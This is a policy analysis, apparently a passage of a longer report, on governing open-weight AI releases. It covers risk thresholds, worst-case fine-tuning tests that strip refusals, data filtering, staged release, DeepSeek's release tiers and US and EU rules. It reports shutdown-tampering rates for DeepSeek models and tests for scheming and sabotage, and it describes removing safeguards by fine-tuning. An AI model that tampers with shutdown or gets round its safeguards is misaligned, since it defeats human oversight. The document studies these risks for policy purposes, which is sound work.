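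Capability thresholds can trigger measures short of a ban. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Green models can be released as open weights with normal documentation, yellow models get a restricted or gradual release, and red models stay unpublished until the developer has evaluated them again. They reserve the most demanding tests for open models that exceed the closed frontier and propose only light measures for those well below it.

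They don't say how much lower the threshold should be, which is the main gap. They recommend an overall judgement about the model, its likely users and society's defences, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

They also leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia's own results for DeepSeek are a reason to reconsider, because if the provider's filters cut shutdown tampering from 40% to 12%, people who run the weights without those filters lose that protection.

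### Does this favour closed developers?

Open developers can fairly complain that such a rule would stop them from giving away an ability that a closed developer could still sell, even if the two models were equally capable. Customers who wanted that ability would have to pay the closed developer for it.

The complaint is stronger where closed safeguards are weak. If a filter stops 95% of harmful requests, an attacker who tries 50 different wordings has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. A developer that monitors usage can prevent this by noticing the pattern and closing the account. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can also override its safeguards. And anyone who stole the weights could use the model as if it were open-weight, even though no one had tested it for open release.

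A regulator can address much of this by applying the higher threshold only to closed developers who show that outsiders have tried to break their safeguards and that their weights are secure. Developers would lose the higher threshold if either the safeguards or the security failed. A closed model with poor security would then face the same limit as an open one.

Open developers would still be at some disadvantage, because they can't withdraw a released model. The benefits of openness should count too, because a rule that considered only risk would hold back some models that do more good than harm. Tse and colleagues list several benefits, including offline use and versions for languages that large companies neglect.

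### Worst-case tests of gpt-oss and Inkling

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how the company tested gpt-oss before publishing it. They called the method malicious fine-tuning:

1. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests.
2. To make it better at biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, and gave it a web browser.
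3. To make it better at hacking, they trained it in a coding environment on security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than the other open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions.

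The American company Thinking Machines used a similar approach in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, early testing by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study. FAR.AI examined weapons and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. In the fine-tuning study, the company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models.

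| | gpt-oss (2025) | Inkling (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What fine-tuning did | Removed refusals and added skill in biology and hacking | Removed refusals |
| Role of outsiders | Reviewed the method | Tested the model before release |
| Comparison models | o3, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking | Existing open-weight models, not named |
| Result | Below o3, possibly slightly above open models in biology | Comparable to existing open models |

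OpenAI's fine-tuning was closer to a real worst case. Making a model obey reveals the skills it already has, but a well-funded attacker would also try to add new ones. Thinking Machines' post gives no scores either, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was. However, Thinking Machines' outside testers worked with the model, while OpenAI's reviewers mainly commented on the company's plans.

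Neither study can prove that a model will remain safe, because someone may later find better methods. Tse and colleagues say a thorough test should also cover techniques such as pruning, merging with other models and editing the weights directly. They also cite research showing that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so a reassuring result for a small model is weak evidence that a larger one from the same family is safe.

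A worst-case test needs a realistic budget. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1 would cost roughly $440,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A tester who spent a hundredth of that could rule out dangerous modifications by an amateur, but not by a government or a rich criminal group.

### How small increases in risk add up

Thinking Machines applied a marginal-risk standard to Inkling, asking whether it would add material risk beyond the open models people could already download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out the reasoning behind this standard. An analyst should name the threat, establish how serious it is without open models and how well present defences work, and only then assess how much risk the open model adds. The analyst should also consider how easily defenders could deal with the added risk,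 and state the uncertainties.

The standard prevents pointless restrictions. If ten free models can already write a convincing phishing email, withholding an eleventh protects nobody.

Its weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, ten releases raise it by 63%:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

Every developer in the series could truthfully report that its own model added little.

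Defences can offset part of the growth. The last column assumes that they reduce the risk by 3% between one release and the next.

| Number of releases | Total increase if each adds 5% | With defences improving by 3% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 28% | 10% |
| 10 | 63% | 20% |
| 20 | 165% | 44% |

To keep the risk constant, defences would have to reduce it by about 4.8% each time. That is possible in principle, but software maintainers are falling behind on repairs, so we can't assume it is happening.

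Supporters of the standard reasonably reply that refusing the tenth release doesn't undo the other nine. The tenth developer would withhold its model while attackers still had one almost as good. Refusing makes sense only if it stops the increase, which requires the other developers to hold back too.

Not all real releases add 5%. Many add nothing because they are weaker than models already in circulation. But tests are too imprecise to distinguish releases that add nothing from those that add 5%. On a 100-question test, a model that gets about half right has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so an increase of a few points would look like no difference. After several such releases, the total increase could be large.

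One remedy is to also compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model at the end of 2025. If the limit were a 25% increase over that baseline, the fifth release in the example would exceed it. But a fixed baseline would eventually block models that add nothing to what anyone can already download. Exceeding the limit therefore works better as a signal to governments that defences need funding, or that developers should agree on a common limit, than as a reason to block a release automatically.

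Comparing an open release only with closed models of the same ability understates the risk it adds, because an attacker using a closed model has to get past its safeguards and may lose the account.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

More open models could pass a worst-case test if they never learned the dangerous material. Someone can quickly train a model to stop refusing, but would have to teach it missing knowledge from scratch.

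The best-known evidence is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

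O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could. Some of those methods are very fragile. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid a technique meant to remove knowledge from a model.

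The attack still took little compute. By the usual formula, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly ten chip-hours. A determined team could afford thousands of times as much, so the result is best read as protection against people with little money or little suitable text. Attackers might find it harder to collect hundreds of millions of tokens of specialised text than to pay for the chips.

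The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. A worst-case test should therefore give the model internet access, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Nobody has published an equally thorough result for a model the size of Kimi K3, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing facts by reasoning.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines points out that much biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents. Hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. This may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro still performed well in AISI's simulated attacks after Moonshot cut hacking data from its training.

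A developer also has to filter its data before training. If a finished model fails its worst-case test because the data contained too much dangerous information, the reliable fix is to retrain it, which could cost millions of dollars. Some researchers are trying to avoid retraining by confining certain abilities to a separate part of the network, which the developer could withhold at release. According to Tse and colleagues, this has worked only in small models so far.

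### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. Thinking Machines suggests first giving a limited group access through a hosted service, then opening the monitored service to everyone, and publishing the weights last. Before releasing the weights, the developer can let customers fine-tune the model for their own work on its servers, while still being able to watch for misuse and end their access.

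Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, called Tinker, so the plan fits its business, but the reasoning also applies to other companies. Monitored use shows what people try to do with the model, which a worst-case test can't predict. Vetted researchers can study the weights before attackers have them.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, report that security partners first tried the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered it more widely as a service, and published the weights after finishing the safety evaluations. Anthropic's tests later showed that the safeguards in the published weights were easy to bypass, so the staged release gave defenders time but did not make the model itself safer.

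The length of the delay limits how many flaws maintainers can fix before a model's weights are released. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Open-source maintainers have been fixing about 100 Anthropic-reported flaws a month, and at that rate they could fix fewer than 40 in eleven days.

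Hosting a model for several months takes chips that a small developer may not have. Moonshot itself ran short of chips within days. A government that wanted longer stages could provide public computing time in return for early access for hospitals and utilities.

Some developers might prefer to send the weights only to approved users. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. If each of 50 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. Access through a server is safer because users never hold the weights.

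Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move from one release stage to the next, or what should stop it. Without such conditions, staging only delays the full release. A developer could, for example, commit in advance not to move to the next stage until the maintainers of the most widely used software have fixed the serious flaws the model found.

### DeepSeek's release tiers

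DeepSeek adopted several of these ideas as company policy on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of how it manages severe risks. The company still intends to publish weights, but they now need a separate decision because approval for its hosted service no longer covers them.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model gets a separate rating in each area, so a dangerous capability in one isn't obscured by averaging across all of them.

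| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against the company's red lines, risk-reducing measures, committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The same analysis must show a documented safety margin below the red line, and the committee must approve |

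Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that run on its servers. For L2 models, it will also consider a staged release and favour safeguards that still work after release. 程 (2026) adds in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a detailed account in Chinese, that the company will record each model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. This addresses the problem of many small increases in risk adding up.

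But the tiers have the same flaw as Meta's threshold, because they depend on what other companies do. If a competitor publishes a model well past DeepSeek's red line for cyberattacks, any slightly weaker DeepSeek model becomes L1 and no longer needs the red-line analysis. An L3 model also drops to L2 once closed developers surpass it. DeepSeek could fix this by applying its red lines to all three tiers.

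Outsiders will find it hard to check DeepSeek's decisions. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. The approving committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams, including managers, lawyers and product staff. It invites outside experts when necessary, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). The committee could be strict, but its members work for a company that benefits from the release.

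Even so, the policy goes further for open weights than the American government's does.

### The White House exemption

The White House's August 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models exempts open-weight models, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models made by US companies. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot confirm its exact wording.

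The text of Executive Order 14409 contains no such exemption. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's test of cyber abilities, which an open model can meet as easily as a closed one. Officials apparently added the exemption when they wrote the detailed rules, so they could remove it without a new order. Open developers might not find out until someone leaked the change.

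There is a case for leaving open-weight models out of the review. The best open models, especially American ones, trail the closed frontier by months, so reviewers will usually have seen the same abilities in a closed model first. The review is also voluntary, and Chinese developers are unlikely to take part, so including open models would mostly add work for American companies that are already behind.

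The case against the exemption is that publishing the weights lets people use an ability without its safeguards. An open release changes who can use a skill, even if officials studied the same skill in a closed model six months earlier. The exemption also gives companies a reason to choose the one form of release that nobody can reverse, because doing so avoids a 30-day review. Few companies would give away their best product for that reason alone, but the rule shouldn't reward that choice.

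Exempt models might face review later if their abilities jump, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) from 新华网, China's state news agency. The later review would help only if the government learned of the jump before the developer published the weights, which would require the testing that the exemption avoids.

The arrangement may also disadvantage open developers. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House largely left them out of its preview of the framework, so they can't prepare for when it applies to them.

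The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their models pose systemic risks, in which case they have the same main duties as developers of closed models. This seems a better basis for a threshold because it spares the many harmless open models while still covering the few dangerous ones. However, the Act doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be for open weights, which can't be recalled once released.

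### What a government can enforce

#### Foreign weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so an American or European threshold applies to them only when they enter the local market. A regulator can fine companies that offer these models there or can forbid public bodies from using them, but it can't stop someone from downloading them from a server abroad.

China's government could do much more, because any limits it imposed would reach the developers that Western rules can't. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, recalls that observers have expected it to force developers towards closed models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet the open releases have continued. For now, voluntary policies like DeepSeek's are the main restraint on these models. Foreign governments have an interest in making those policies stricter, and could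 help by offering Chinese developers free testing or sharing non-secret test methods with them.

A purely national rule would still stop domestic developers from being the first to publish a model with a dangerous ability. But it would give defenders only the time foreign developers needed to catch up, and it would weaken the domestic industry.

#### Copies already downloaded

Withdrawing an open-weight model achieves little once people have copied it. After Stable Diffusion 1.5's release, people discovered that the image generator could produce sexual images of children. Its distributor eventually took the model down, but copies remain in circulation, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

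Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model and its variants, which stops casual users. Tse and colleagues warn that people often repost altered models without the original licence's restrictions, so a site has to search for the variants itself. Developers can hide a fingerprint in the weights that makes copies easier to trace, but a skilled person can remove it.

EU rules on modified general-purpose models miss some of the most worrying changes. Someone who alters a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is large enough, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it doesn't take on those duties. A rule that covered such changes would have to depend on what the modification does. Prosecutors could then charge someone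 who knowingly distributes a version built for attacks, however little compute it took to make.

#### Export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover published weights. In May 2025, before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

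Leaving out published weights followed the general approach of American export law, which mostly doesn't control technology that is already public. Requiring a licence to send a foreign customer something they can download makes little sense. The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos worked because Anthropic could switch off access. The same order against a published model would have removed the official copy, but all the other copies would still have worked.

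To have an effect, a control would have to forbid publishing the weights, which American courts might not allow. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption exports, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. No court has settled whether it also protects model weights. The government could argue that weights are more like a machine than an essay because nobody can read them, but a developer would have a serious case if officials blocked a release without strong evidence of danger.

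#### A safe harbor for open developers

A government can do little about an open-weight model after its release, so it needs developers to test carefully beforehand. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, has proposed a safe harbor that would protect these developers from liability if they met certain conditions.

Legal protection in return for testing would reverse an incentive not to test. A developer that runs a worst-case test and finds something worrying has created a document that a victim's lawyer could later use in court, a risk it could have avoided by not testing. Legal uncertainty can therefore discourage testing, especially at small companies that can't afford a long lawsuit.

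The value of a safe harbor depends on what developers must do to qualify. If publishing a policy were enough, the safe harbor would remove the threat of lawsuits in exchange for almost nothing. Victims would suffer most, because the person who misused the model may be anonymous or abroad, and the developer could be the only one they can sue. A fair version might require a worst-case test with a realistic budget, partial replication of that test by outsiders, a public summary, and a waiting period in which defenders can use the model before others do.

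The protection should cover misuse that a careful test would not have revealed, but not a developer that hid a bad result or published a model above the danger level. It should not end if someone discovers a better attack two years later, because the developer can no longer act on the discovery. A closed developer can still act, so lawmakers have less reason to give it the same lasting protection.
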